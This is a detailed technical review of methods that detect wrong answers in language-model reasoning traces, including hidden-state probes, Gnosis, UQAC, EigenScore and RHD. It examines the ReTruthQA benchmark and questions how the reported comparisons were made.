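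A token can also attract attention because of its position. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compares how models attend to a real trace and to a shuffled one. The difference was 7 to 19 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 but only 0 to 6 points for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, which suggests that DeepSeek-R1's attention depends more on what the steps contain. Some of the models in the UQAC study were not much larger than the small Qwen3 model. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed a difference of 7 to 15 points in cases where the trace apparently did not decide the answer, so even attention that depends on content does not prove influence. The same doubt applies to methods that use attention to choose which steps of a trace to keep.

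Li, Qiang and colleagues measured how much attention contributes to their method. On three of the smallest models, they skipped the attention chain and selected up to ten tokens from the whole response by similarity to the answer. AUROC fell by 0.010 on GSM8K, 0.018 on MATH and 0.014 on BBH. On MATH, the average calibration error for these models was 42.3 with the plain answer probability, 25.0 with similarity alone and 22.5 with the full method. Similarity alone accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the improvement in calibration, though it ignores how the model used the steps.

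## Gnosis and other trained readers of a model's internal states

EigenScore and UQAC apply formulas that researchers chose in advance. Researchers can also train a small classifier, usually called a probe, to detect wrong answers from a model's internal activity. They record this activity while the model answers many questions, label each answer right or wrong, and train the probe to predict the labels. The language model stays unchanged. The probe may rely on any pattern that predicts the labels, including patterns that have little to do with what the model has learned.

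### A probe at each intermediate answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "wait" and carry on. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether the hidden state at such a point indicates that the answer is correct. They used six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They cut each trace into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had Gemini 2.0 Flash extract the answer from each chunk and compare it with the reference. For each chunk, the probe receives e, the last-layer hidden state at the last token, and computes the probability that the chunk's answer is right:

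p = σ(ReLU(e·W₁ + b₁)·W₂ + b₂)

The W and b terms are numbers learned in training, ReLU replaces negative values with 0, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. In 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, Zhang and colleagues ended up with a simpler probe that had no middle layer and relied on a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state.

The table gives AUROCs for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

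| Probe trained on | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Harder competition mathematics (AIME) | Logic puzzles (KnowLogic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes transferred well between the two easier mathematics sets but poorly from mathematics to logic. Transfer hurt calibration more. Calibration error was 0.10 or less in 21 of 24 combinations when training and test questions came from the same dataset, but 0.25 to 0.31 when this Llama model's probes were tested on AIME. The study's best-known result, an AUROC above 0.9 on AIME for a 32-billion-parameter model, comes from only 104 intermediate answers to 25 problems.

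Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the Llama model as soon as an intermediate answer scored above a threshold. On MATH, a threshold of 0.85 saved about 24% of the tokens and gave 88.2% accuracy. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% and matched the 88.6% accuracy of the full traces. Stopping every trace after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at a similar number of tokens.

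In NYU Shanghai's news article about the study, *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, co-author Chen Zhao concludes that models have a sense of being right but do not use it on their own. The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that a program can often predict from hidden states when it is safe to stop the model's reasoning. A probe that only recognised easy questions could achieve part of the saving by stopping the model early on those.

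### How Gnosis reads a whole response

A probe of this kind sees one hidden state per answer. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, built Gnosis to use the entire response. It works in five steps:

1. Let the model answer as usual. Record the last-layer hidden state of every token in the question and response, along with attention maps from one layer in five. An attention map is a table of one attention head's weights, with a row and a column for every token.
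2. Shrink these records to a fixed size. Pool the hidden states into 192 positions and each attention map into a grid of 256 × 256 cells.
3. Summarise the hidden states. A small network detects patterns among neighbouring positions, and an attention-based network combines all the positions into a single vector, z_hid.
4. Summarise the attention. For each map, a small image-processing network and a set of fixed statistics describe how concentrated the attention is and how far back it reaches. Another network combines the results across heads and layers into a second vector, z_attn.
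5. Join the two vectors and convert them to the probability that the answer is correct, p = σ(g([z_hid; z_attn])), where g is one more small network.

In a 12,000-token response, each of the 192 positions covers about 62 tokens, so a single wrong date shares its position with several dozen other words. The output is one number for the whole response.

Gnosis has about 5 million parameters. To train it, Ghasemabadi and Niu had each language model answer about 14,000 competition mathematics problems twice and 40,000 trivia questions once. A program labelled the answers by comparing them with the references, so nobody had to annotate anything by hand. Training minimises the average of

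loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A score of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the answer is right and 2.30 if it is wrong, which discourages confident mistakes. For the largest model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, generating the answers and training Gnosis took about 12 hours on two graphics processors and cost about $25.

### Benchmarks and baselines

Ghasemabadi and Niu tested Gnosis on competition mathematics, on trivia questions it had not seen in training, and on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects. One baseline was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read each question and answer and gave a score from 0 to 1. The table shows AUROCs for some of the comparisons.

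| Task | Model that answered | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | Gnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-20B | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Trivia | Qwen3 1.7B | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Trivia | Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Trivia | Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Trivia | gpt-oss-20B | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3 1.7B | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.67 | 0.74 |
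| MMLU-Pro | gpt-oss-20B | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Ghasemabadi and Niu write that Gnosis consistently outperforms large external judges, but Gemini won three of these nine comparisons. Gnosis also had an advantage on trivia, because its training questions came from the same collection as the test questions. MMLU-Pro, which it had not trained on, is a fairer test of how well it generalises. Gnosis scored 0.74 to 0.82 there across four models, compared with 0.61 to 0.74 for a simple measure of how widely each model spreads its token probabilities.

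On Qwen3 1.7B, Gnosis beat a version of the probe by Zhang and colleagues, scoring 0.95 against 0.86 on mathematics, 0.87 against 0.71 on trivia and 0.80 against 0.69 on MMLU-Pro. Ghasemabadi and Niu conclude that evidence of correctness is spread over the whole response and not concentrated in the last token. But in another of their experiments, a simple network that was given the average of all the hidden states scored only 0.82 on mathematics, less than the probe, which used a single token. The way Gnosis combines information from the whole response, and not just its access to it, must therefore account for much of its lead.

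Gnosis scored 0.92 on mathematics with either hidden states or attention alone, and 0.95 with both. On trivia, it scored 0.87 with hidden states alone, and adding attention did not improve the score. Attention seems to contribute more when the response contains extended reasoning, though this does not necessarily mean that Gnosis checks the reasoning.

Calibration was mostly good, with errors between 0.04 and 0.09 on mathematics, but the error reached 0.17 for gpt-oss-20B on trivia. All these results exclude responses without a valid final answer. This matters most for Qwen3 8B, whose most common failure on mathematics was giving no valid answer, which happened on 36% of the problems, compared with 14% where it gave a wrong one.

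Gnosis takes about 25 milliseconds per response. An 8-billion-parameter reward model, a separate network trained to score answers, took 930 milliseconds for responses of up to 12,000 tokens and 2,465 milliseconds for responses of up to 24,000. Collecting the attention maps still takes more computing resources as responses get longer, and a single map for 12,000 tokens has 144 million cells.

### Larger models and unfinished answers

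A network trained on one model's activity might be useless for another. Ghasemabadi and Niu trained Gnosis on Qwen3 1.7B and applied it to the activity of Qwen3 4B Thinking without further training. The results were close to those of a version trained on the larger model:

| Task | Trained on the 4B model | Trained on the 1.7B model | Reward model with 8B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
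| Trivia | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

With Qwen3 8B, the transferred version scored 0.84 on trivia, against 0.86 for one trained on that model, and the two tied at 0.83 on MMLU-Pro. Transfer worked best between models that write in a similar style, and Ghasemabadi and Niu do not recommend Gnosis for unrelated models. Developers could save money by training Gnosis on a small model. But successful transfer means that Gnosis relies largely on patterns the models share, which could be signs of faulty reasoning or signs that a question is hard for the whole family.

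Gnosis was trained only on complete responses, but it also worked on unfinished ones. After 40% of a mathematics response, it matched what the reward model and the single-token probe achieved on full responses. A developer could use this early score to stop a failing attempt or pass the question to a stronger model. Because the final length of a response isn't known in advance, the developer would need to decide when to check the score using something other than the percentage completed, such as the number of tokens so far.

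### A falling score does not explain the error

Running a probe repeatedly produces a series of scores. In the bridge example, the probability of a correct answer might be 0.8 after step 2 and 0.3 after step 3. A developer would learn that failure had become likely around step 3, but not that the date was wrong.

Even the timing is unreliable. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, compared probes with a more direct measurement on difficult mathematics problems. They cut wrong traces from Qwen3 4B and 8B at many points, had the model continue several times from each, and counted how often it reached the right answer. If V_t is that success rate after step t, the best rate still ahead is

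V*_t = max(V_t, V_{t+1}, …, V_T)

where T is the last step. They define the failing step as the first one at which V*_t is 0.1 or less. If the success rates after four steps are 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 and 0, the failing step is the fourth. The second step causes only a temporary drop, from which the model recovers.

A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right had an AUROC of 0.81 on both models. Predictions based on eleven features of the visible text, such as sentence length and how often the model checked its work, had an AUROC of 0.78 on the 4B model and 0.77 on the 8B model. On the 8B model, the probe gave a final score of 0.5 or higher to 81% of the traces that a particular step had made unrecoverable, so it missed most of the cases where step-by-step diagnosis would be most useful.

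The researchers also trained a probe to find the failing step in the 4B model's traces. Because failing steps tend to come late, they compared the probe with a rule that always picks the same fraction of the way through a trace. The probe did not beat this rule in any of ten runs, though an average of five probes did slightly better than the rule under one of two training settings. Subhnil and colleagues suspect that their labels, which are based on 4 to 16 continuations at each point, are too noisy to show everything the probes detected. A better probe may still be possible, but even a perfect one would only locate the step after which the model stops recovering. That step might contain no false statement, and an earlier false statement might not be marked as the failing step because the model often corrects it.

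### How much comes from the question

Probes can also use the shortcut of recognising the kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. Seo and colleagues try to subtract the effect of this shortcut, and call their estimate of it the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). To calculate it, they use sBERT, a language model with only 22.7 million parameters, to turn each question into a vector. They then train a classifier on these vectors to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B will answer correctly. sBERT is too small to hold many facts and has no access to LLaMA's internal activity, so they treat the classifier's AUROC as the part of a probe's score that comes from the question.

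Some clues are obvious, such as the type of answer a question asks for. LLaMA-3-8B answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions in the Mintaka dataset correctly but only 40% of those asking for a number. Other clues come from flawed labels. One question asks what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in, and the only accepted answer is physics, although he was also a mathematician. A classifier can learn from such labels that LLaMA's answers to questions about fields of work are often marked wrong.

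Seo and colleagues then reduced these clues by removing certain question types, such as yes-or-no questions, or by testing on topics absent from the training data. The table compares AQE with a probe on LLaMA's hidden states before and after these changes. Questions in ParaRel, Mintaka and HotpotQA have short factual answers, while those in Explain require a description of a person, place or work.

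| Dataset | AQE | Probe | Difference | AQE after changes | Probe after changes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| HotpotQA | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.104 | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

(Seo and colleagues give 0.085 for Mintaka and 0.122 for HotpotQA before the changes, apparently because they subtracted figures that belong to another dataset.)

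On the original ParaRel, the probe scored 0.888, only slightly better than predictions made from the question alone. Its score fell to 0.703 on new topics, so the original figure overstates how well it would work when users ask about something else. The probe always did better than the question alone, however, so the shortcut of judging by the question doesn't fully explain its performance.

The subtraction is only approximate. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a probe has less room to improve on AQE where AQE is high, and the two kinds of information may overlap. A larger text model might also extract more from the question than sBERT does. But information available before the answer can be specific to the model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* describes probes that predict success in mathematics and programming from activity recorded before the model writes anything. They predicted success much better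 than question length and word frequencies did, and the difficulty they measured differed from difficulty for humans.

Seo and colleagues tested three detectors that make their prediction before the model answers. One uses the probabilities of the first answer token, one is a three-layer probe on a hidden state, and one combines the two. The researchers calculated the difference from AQE only for the two detectors that use hidden states. The simplest detector, which uses only first-token probabilities, sometimes generalised best. When the prompt told the model to answer in one word, that detector scored 0.731 on ParaRel's new topics, compared with 0.703 for the probe.

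They did not test Gnosis, and they warn against assuming that their results apply to multi-step reasoning. Gnosis reads the complete response, which contains much more evidence about a particular attempt than the question does. But it also receives the hidden states of the question, and its tests mix easy and hard problems. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) argues that a probe is evidence of internal knowledge only to the extent that it beats a classifier using features of the prompt. Ghasemabadi and Niu do not report this comparison, which the 2026 paper says studies usually omit.

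A detector can have a high AUROC even if it cannot tell right from wrong responses to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) describes two questions with ten responses each, where a score has an AUROC of 0.9 over all twenty responses but only 0.5 within each question. This could happen if the model got nine responses right on the easier question and one right on the harder one, and a detector gave every response to the easier question 0.8 and every response to the harder one 0.2.

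Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses this as a formula:

AUROC = λ × AUROC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUROC between questions

Here λ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both responses answer the same question. In the example, 18 of the 100 pairs do. If researchers collect only one response per question, λ is 0, and they cannot tell from the result whether a detector's score depends on the attempt or just on the question's difficulty. Bulut found that a difficulty estimate made without the trace scored 0.873 on 192,000 responses from DeepSeek-R1. He also rebuilt a published type of probe that uses the first few tokens of a trace. It scored 0.849 across all problems but 0.496 when comparing responses to the same problem, which is no better than guessing.

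Other evidence shows that probes can detect something about the attempt itself. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tested a probe on a 2.6-billion-parameter model's responses to logic puzzles. The probe used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and the test excluded responses that had already stated an answer by then. Given a right and a wrong response to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, though there were only 73 pairs. A language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so much of the evidence was visible in the text. The test was inconclusive on school mathematics.

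Gnosis probably detects more than difficulty, since it reads far more of each attempt than these early probes, but its published results do not show how much more. Researchers could measure this by sampling several responses per question and calculating its AUROC within each question. A score based only on difficulty would still help someone decide which answers to check by hand, because hard questions produce more errors, but it would be useless to a developer choosing the best of several attempts at the same problem.

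## The ReTruthQA experiment behind the criticism

Sun and colleagues compared detectors on right and wrong responses to the same questions, so a detector could not do well just by recognising hard questions. Their May 2025 paper introduced the ReTruthQA test set and their own detector, Reasoning Hallucination Detection (RHD). Their criticism of self-awareness methods is a single sentence in the discussion of the results. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference under a new title, *Mechanistic Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

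### Building a set of convincing mistakes

The mathematics problems in ReTruthQA come from three collections of competition problems, and the science questions come from GPQA, a multiple-choice test at PhD level. Sun and colleagues added 1,000 multi-hop questions, which require several facts, like the bridge question. They sampled 20 responses to each question from two reasoning models with 7 and 14 billion parameters (7B and 14B below). Both are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its much larger R1 model.

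A trace counted as hallucinated only if its final answer was wrong and it contained a step after which the model almost never recovered. To check a step, the researchers cut the trace there, had the model continue 16 times, and required more than 90% of the continuations (at least 15) to fail. They found the step with a form of binary search, testing the middle of the trace and then repeatedly halving the part that must contain the turning point. For a trace of 64 steps, this takes about six cuts and 96 continuations, whereas testing every step would take 1,024. The bridge trace would qualify if the model, continuing from the line with the false date, still answered "the Eiffel Tower" at least 15 times out of 16.

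A model can also guess the right option on a multiple-choice science question, so the researchers continued the correct science traces several times too. They labelled a trace truthful only if more than 90% of its continuations reached the right answer.

They then had GPT-4o-mini score the soundness of the wrong traces and removed those with plainly illogical reasoning, which do not fit their definition of a reasoning hallucination. Finally, two annotators with at least an undergraduate background in computer science checked borderline cases, with three minutes for a multi-hop trace, five for mathematics and eight for science. If they found no error in that time but the answer was wrong, the trace stayed in the set as a hallucination.

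Sun and colleagues estimate that a typical trace runs 2,000 to 3,000 words and that people read 200 to 300 words per minute. At 300 words per minute, an annotator would cover about 900 words in the three-minute limit and 1,500 in the five-minute limit, too few to finish a typical trace. Annotators may therefore have missed some errors because they never reached them, rather than because the argument persuaded them.

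The GPT-4o-mini filter may also have affected the comparison of detectors. It removed errors that one OpenAI model could recognise, so the remaining set was probably harder for another, GPT-4o, which was one of the judges.

| Subject | Questions | Traces | Truthful traces per question | Hallucinated traces per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 57 | 417 | 3.35 | 3.96 |
| Science | 88 | 541 | 3.05 | 3.10 |
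| Multi-hop | 184 | 1,186 | 2.74 | 3.70 |

For the main test, the researchers kept one truthful and one hallucinated trace per question. This is a strength of the design because detectors cannot benefit from the question-side shortcut that Seo and colleagues try to subtract. A detector that used only the question would give both traces the same score and have an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

### A reasoning score for each step

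RHD relies on a hypothesis about what a model's layers do. Earlier research suggests that the early layers mostly pass information along, while the later ones do more of the reasoning. Sun and colleagues therefore measure how much the model's prediction changes across its later layers. They use a technique called the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at an intermediate layer into a probability for every possible next token, as if the model had stopped there. They then compare these probabilities with those from the final layer, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

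JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

Suppose an intermediate layer gives 1883 and 1893 a probability of 0.5 each, and the final layer gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The values of m are 0.3 and 0.7, and the divergence is about 0.10. Identical predictions have a divergence of 0, and the maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69. A step's reasoning score is the average divergence over its tokens and the selected layers. Real scores are far smaller than 0.10, so the researchers multiply them by 100,000 to make them readable.

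They interpret a low score as shallow pattern matching and a higher one as deep reasoning. A score above 4 on the enlarged scale suggests what they call overthinking, in which the model "corrects" a step that was already right.

To test this interpretation, *Mechanistic Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) added an irrelevant sentence to each of 300 school mathematics problems and examined the 7B model's correct solutions. GPT-4o judged which steps the sentence had misled. These steps had an average reasoning score of 2.67, compared with 3.27 for other steps, according to an apparently machine-written summary of the paper on the website Paper Notes. This difference does not show that the score measures depth of reasoning, since a prediction could also change late because the model was choosing between two wordings of the same point.

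Sun and colleagues also added the score to the reward in reinforcement learning on 2,000 mathematics problems. Compared with the usual reward, this raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from 77.0% to 78.8% on one mathematics test and from 35.9% to 41.4% on the hardest part of GPQA. On the largest version of GPQA, accuracy fell from 35.9% to 35.7%. These results suggest that the score is related to something useful, but most of the gains are small.

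### Combining the steps into one risk score

RHD calculates four statistics for each trace:

- *Average depth* is the mean reasoning score of all the steps.
- *Early fluctuation* is the standard deviation of the scores in the first half of the trace, divided by their mean. Scores of 2, 4, 2 and 4 give 0.33, and four scores of 3 give 0.
- *Attention to suspect steps* covers the last quarter of the trace. For each of these late steps, RHD finds the five earlier steps that receive the most attention and calculates what share of them are suspect. A step is suspect if its reasoning score is in the lowest quarter for that trace or at least 4.
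- *Correlation with perplexity* measures whether the steps with high reasoning scores are also the ones whose wording the model found improbable.

The risk score is a weighted sum:

risk = α₁ × average depth + α₂ × early fluctuation + α₃ × attention to suspect steps + α₄ × correlation with perplexity

Hallucinated traces fluctuated more in their early steps, with an average of 0.24 against 0.15 for truthful ones, according to the Paper Notes summary. They also paid more attention to suspect steps, at 0.38 against 0.31. For the 7B model on mathematics, the weights were 0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. If a trace had the average values for a hallucination and a correlation of −0.2, its risk would be 0.216 + 0.304 − 0.08 = 0.44. A trace with the truthful averages and a correlation of −0.5 would score 0.18. (The two correlations are invented for the example.)

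The perplexity evidence is the weakest. Steps with high reasoning scores usually had low perplexity. In hallucinated traces, however, steps where the score jumped above 4 had an average perplexity of 1.87, compared with 1.50 for steps from stable stretches of truthful traces. In GPT-4o's evaluations, the step just before such a jump also agreed with the correct answer more often than the step at the jump. Sun and colleagues conclude that very high scores reliably signal overthinking. But they took the two groups of steps from different kinds of trace, so hallucinated traces might simply have higher perplexity in general. They would also need to check whether equally large jumps in truthful traces introduce errors.

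### How the detectors compared

The table gives AUROCs for traces from the 7B model. The process reward model is a separate model trained to grade individual steps. Sun and colleagues tested two such models, and the table shows the better one.

| Method | Mathematics | Science | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the trace | 0.535 | 0.551 | 0.582 |
| Process reward model | 0.660 | 0.615 | 0.569 |
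| Perplexity | 0.703 | 0.543 | 0.643 |
| P(True) | 0.722 | 0.621 | 0.540 |
| UQAC | 0.667 | 0.630 | 0.674 |
| EigenScore | 0.754 | 0.649 | 0.670 |
| Qwen2.5 32B as judge | 0.694 | 0.653 | 0.642 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.751 | 0.705 | 0.712 |
| RHD | 0.798 | 0.653 | 0.736 |

The two self-awareness methods can fairly be called "competitive." EigenScore beat P(True) in all three subjects and came within 0.004 of RHD in science. UQAC beat P(True) in science and, by a wide margin, on multi-hop questions, but did worse than P(True) in mathematics. RHD led in mathematics and on multi-hop questions. GPT-4o beat RHD in science by about five points, even though the test set probably put GPT-4o at a disadvantage.

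The process reward model is the most important baseline for the criticism because it explicitly grades steps. It scored below both EigenScore and UQAC in every subject, so explicit step analysis did not guarantee better detection on these traces. The model's developers had trained it on mathematics, which may explain its low scores in other subjects but not in mathematics.

On the 14B model, the results changed considerably:

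| Method | Mathematics | Science | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the trace | 0.518 | 0.581 | 0.597 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.571 | 0.511 | 0.521 |
| ChainPoll | 0.586 | 0.664 | 0.585 |
| Process reward model (Qwen2.5-PRM-7B) | 0.542 | 0.698 | 0.667 |
| EigenScore | 0.671 | 0.615 | 0.672 |
| Qwen2.5 32B as judge | 0.665 | 0.697 | 0.707 |
| RHD | 0.729 | 0.765 | 0.726 |

RHD led this group in every subject, and its largest lead over EigenScore was 15 points, in science. UQAC scored 0.637 in mathematics and 0.695 on multi-hop questions. Both process reward models now beat EigenScore in science, and one reached 0.727. The results on whether step grading helps in science are therefore opposite for the two models tested.

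SelfCheckGPT was even less stable. On the 7B model it scored 0.773, 0.682 and 0.689 in the three subjects, according to the Paper Notes summary, higher than EigenScore in each. On the 14B model its scores were close to chance in science and on multi-hop questions. Sun and colleagues don't explain the drop.

The summary also lists a higher science AUROC for RHD on the 7B model, 0.719 instead of 0.653, which would put RHD ahead of GPT-4o. Its mathematics and multi-hop results match the original paper, and it doesn't explain why the science score changed. GPT-4o's lead in science therefore applies to the 2025 version and may not hold in the published one.

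EigenScore's results raise a separate problem. The score, as Chen and colleagues defined it, does not depend on the particular answer under review. A truthful and a hallucinated trace for the same question would get the same score, or scores that differed only by chance, so the AUROC on a test with one of each per question would be about 0.5. Sun and colleagues report 0.754, so they must have used something specific to each trace, perhaps the hidden states of its own tokens or new answers sampled partway through it. They do not explain this in their description of the baselines, and their result may be weak evidence about EigenScore as Chen and colleagues designed it.

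### Ranking several traces for one question

In a second test, each detector scored every available trace for a question. The main measure, MC1, is the share of questions where the "most hallucinated" trace gets a higher risk score than every truthful one.

That definition is ambiguous. Sun and colleagues say they follow TruthfulQA, where the scoring uses one answer designated in advance. With about three truthful traces per question, guessing would succeed about a quarter of the time. If the phrase instead means whichever hallucinated trace scores highest, guessing would succeed about half the time, and several detectors would be worse than chance. The first interpretation seems more likely. The paper also reports MC3, the share of hallucinated traces that outrank every truthful one, which could not exceed MC1 on any question under the second interpretation. Yet in science, P(True) has an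 MC3 of 55% and an MC1 of 52%.

The MC1 results for the 7B model were:

| Method | Mathematics | Science | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the trace | 43% | 58% | 51% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 41% | 25% | 40% |
| P(True) | 55% | 52% | 40% |
| Perplexity | 59% | 38% | 57% |
| EigenScore | 46% | 43% | 52% |
| UQAC | 58% | 47% | 66% |
| RHD | 66% | 62% | 77% |

UQAC beat EigenScore in all three subjects here, although EigenScore had the higher AUROC in mathematics and science. Both are classed as self-awareness methods but have different strengths, so general statements about such methods can easily mislead.

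GPT-4o's MC1 score was much lower than its AUROCs would suggest. Ties may be partly responsible. A judge that writes round numbers will often give several traces the same score. A tie counts as half a success in AUROC but as a failure in MC1, where one trace has to outrank all the others. Sun and colleagues take the low MC1 as a sign that such judges struggle with fine comparisons, which could also be true.

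In science, simply treating longer traces as riskier worked better than EigenScore, UQAC or P(True). In the 14B model's ranking results, RHD reached 67% in science and 58% on multi-hop questions, compared with 62% and 54% for UQAC. Scores were lower in mathematics, where RHD reached 37%, just behind perplexity at 38% and ahead of UQAC at 34%.

### Small samples and tuned weights

The mathematics test is too small to separate the leading detectors. Even if the 7B test included all 57 questions, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.72 to 0.88 for RHD's AUROC of 0.798, and the scores of EigenScore, GPT-4o and P(True) all fall inside it. If the detectors scored the same traces, some of the random error would cancel out, so the differences between them could be more reliable than the interval suggests. The Paper Notes summary reports that the conference version marks most of RHD's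 results as statistically significant.

It is not clear, however, that the detectors did score the same traces. MC1 is a number of successes divided by a number of questions, so the published decimals contain clues about how many questions each method faced. These are the unrounded values for multi-hop questions on the 7B model:

| Method | MC1 | Matching fraction |
|---|---|---|
| RHD | 0.7660 | 36/47 |
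| Perplexity | 0.5745 | 27/47 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.4043 | 19/47 |
| UQAC | 0.6623 | 51/77 |
| EigenScore | 0.5195 | 40/77 |
| P(True) | 0.4026 | 31/77 |

Sun and colleagues averaged three runs for methods with a random element, but even then no number of successes out of 47 gives 0.6623. The simplest explanation is that RHD and the self-awareness methods ranked traces for different sets of questions. In that case, UQAC's 66% and RHD's 77% are not directly comparable. This check does not work for the AUROCs, so the problem may or may not affect them.

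RHD also had an advantage in tuning. Sun and colleagues tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each of the four weights, which makes 11⁴ = 14,641 combinations, and chose a separate set for each model, subject and type of test. The weights for the AUROC test were:

| Test | Average depth | Early fluctuation | Attention to suspect steps | Correlation with perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
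| 7B, mathematics | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 7B, science | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 7B, multi-hop | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 14B, mathematics | 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 14B, science | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 14B, multi-hop | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ten of these 24 weights are zero. The largest weight is on attention to suspect steps in three rows, early fluctuation in two and average depth in one. Sun and colleagues see this variation as evidence that hallucinations follow different patterns in different subjects, but it could equally come from fitting the weights to small samples. Someone using RHD on legal questions would not know which row to copy, and would need labelled traces to find new weights. The researchers tuned each baseline only within the ranges its inventors had proposed.

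RHD's weights were chosen by two-fold validation, which normally means tuning on one half of the data and testing on the other, then swapping the halves. That would protect against overfitting, but it would also produce two sets of weights for each test, and the paper lists only one. Some of RHD's scores may therefore come from traces that were also used to choose the weights. However, changing individual weights between 0.1 and 0.9 made only a limited difference to RHD's ranking results on the 7B model's mathematics and multi-hop questions.

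Sun and colleagues also removed each statistic in turn and repeated the ranking test. Removing early fluctuation on the 7B model's science questions cut MC1 from 62% to 45%, the largest effect. Elsewhere, removing a statistic often changed nothing, because its weight was already zero. On the 14B model's science questions, however, removing average depth raised MC1 from 67% to 72%, although its listed weight in that test was zero and removing it should have had no effect.

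### A remark about the results

The criticism appears in a paragraph that gives each group of baselines about one sentence, and the sentence right after the criticism is about trace length. Uncertainty-based methods are sensitive to length, process reward models generalise poorly, and "Self-awareness methods perform competitively but lack explicit reasoning analysis."

The remark is a reasonable description of what EigenScore and UQAC calculate, since neither method assesses individual steps. But its place in the paragraph suggests that these methods scored lower than RHD because they lack this analysis, and Sun and colleagues did not test that. They could have added RHD's step statistics to EigenScore and measured the improvement, or shuffled the steps to see whether RHD lost its advantage. They only removed parts of RHD, which shows how much RHD depends on its own statistics. EigenScore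 and UQAC also differ from RHD in many other ways, including how much tuning they received.

Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) made a similar complaint a month later in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, writing that existing detectors mostly measure uncertainty about the answer and often miss errors in the reasoning trace. Fang and colleagues have since tested RHD alongside P(True) and EigenScore on other datasets.

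### Whether RHD analyses the reasoning

RHD comes closer to analysing reasoning than EigenScore does. It divides the trace into steps, scores each one, and considers where the steps occur and which earlier steps the later ones draw on. A developer could plot the reasoning scores and see where they jump. RHD does perform "explicit reasoning analysis" if the term means describing how the model's processing changes from step to step.

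However, RHD does not check whether the steps are correct. In the bridge example, it doesn't compare 1893 with the real date or test whether step 4 follows from step 3. If the model had firmly learned the wrong year, the reasoning score for that line might look normal. Sun and colleagues say one of their statistics measures attention to "earlier incorrect steps", but it identifies those steps by their unusual scores, and they may be right or wrong. The lowest quarter of the scores in a trace always counts as suspect, so even a flawless proof has suspect steps. Someone given a list of suspect steps would still have to check whether any contained an error.

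The boundary between RHD and the methods it outperformed is also less clear than the criticism implies. RHD relies on internal representations too, so it fits Sun and colleagues' definition of a self-awareness method. On the 7B model's multi-hop questions, attention to suspect steps was the only statistic with a weight above zero. RHD's score of 0.736 there came from following attention back through the trace, which is also how UQAC begins.

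## Why one confidence score does not show which step is wrong

RHD calculates a score for every step, but it ends the same way as P(True), EigenScore, UQAC and Gnosis, with one number for the whole response. Such a detector is a function

s = f(p, C, a)

where p is the prompt, C the trace, a the answer and s the score. Suppose that two traces fail at different steps and get the same score. Anyone who tries to work out the failing step from the score alone must name the same step for both, and will be wrong about at least one.

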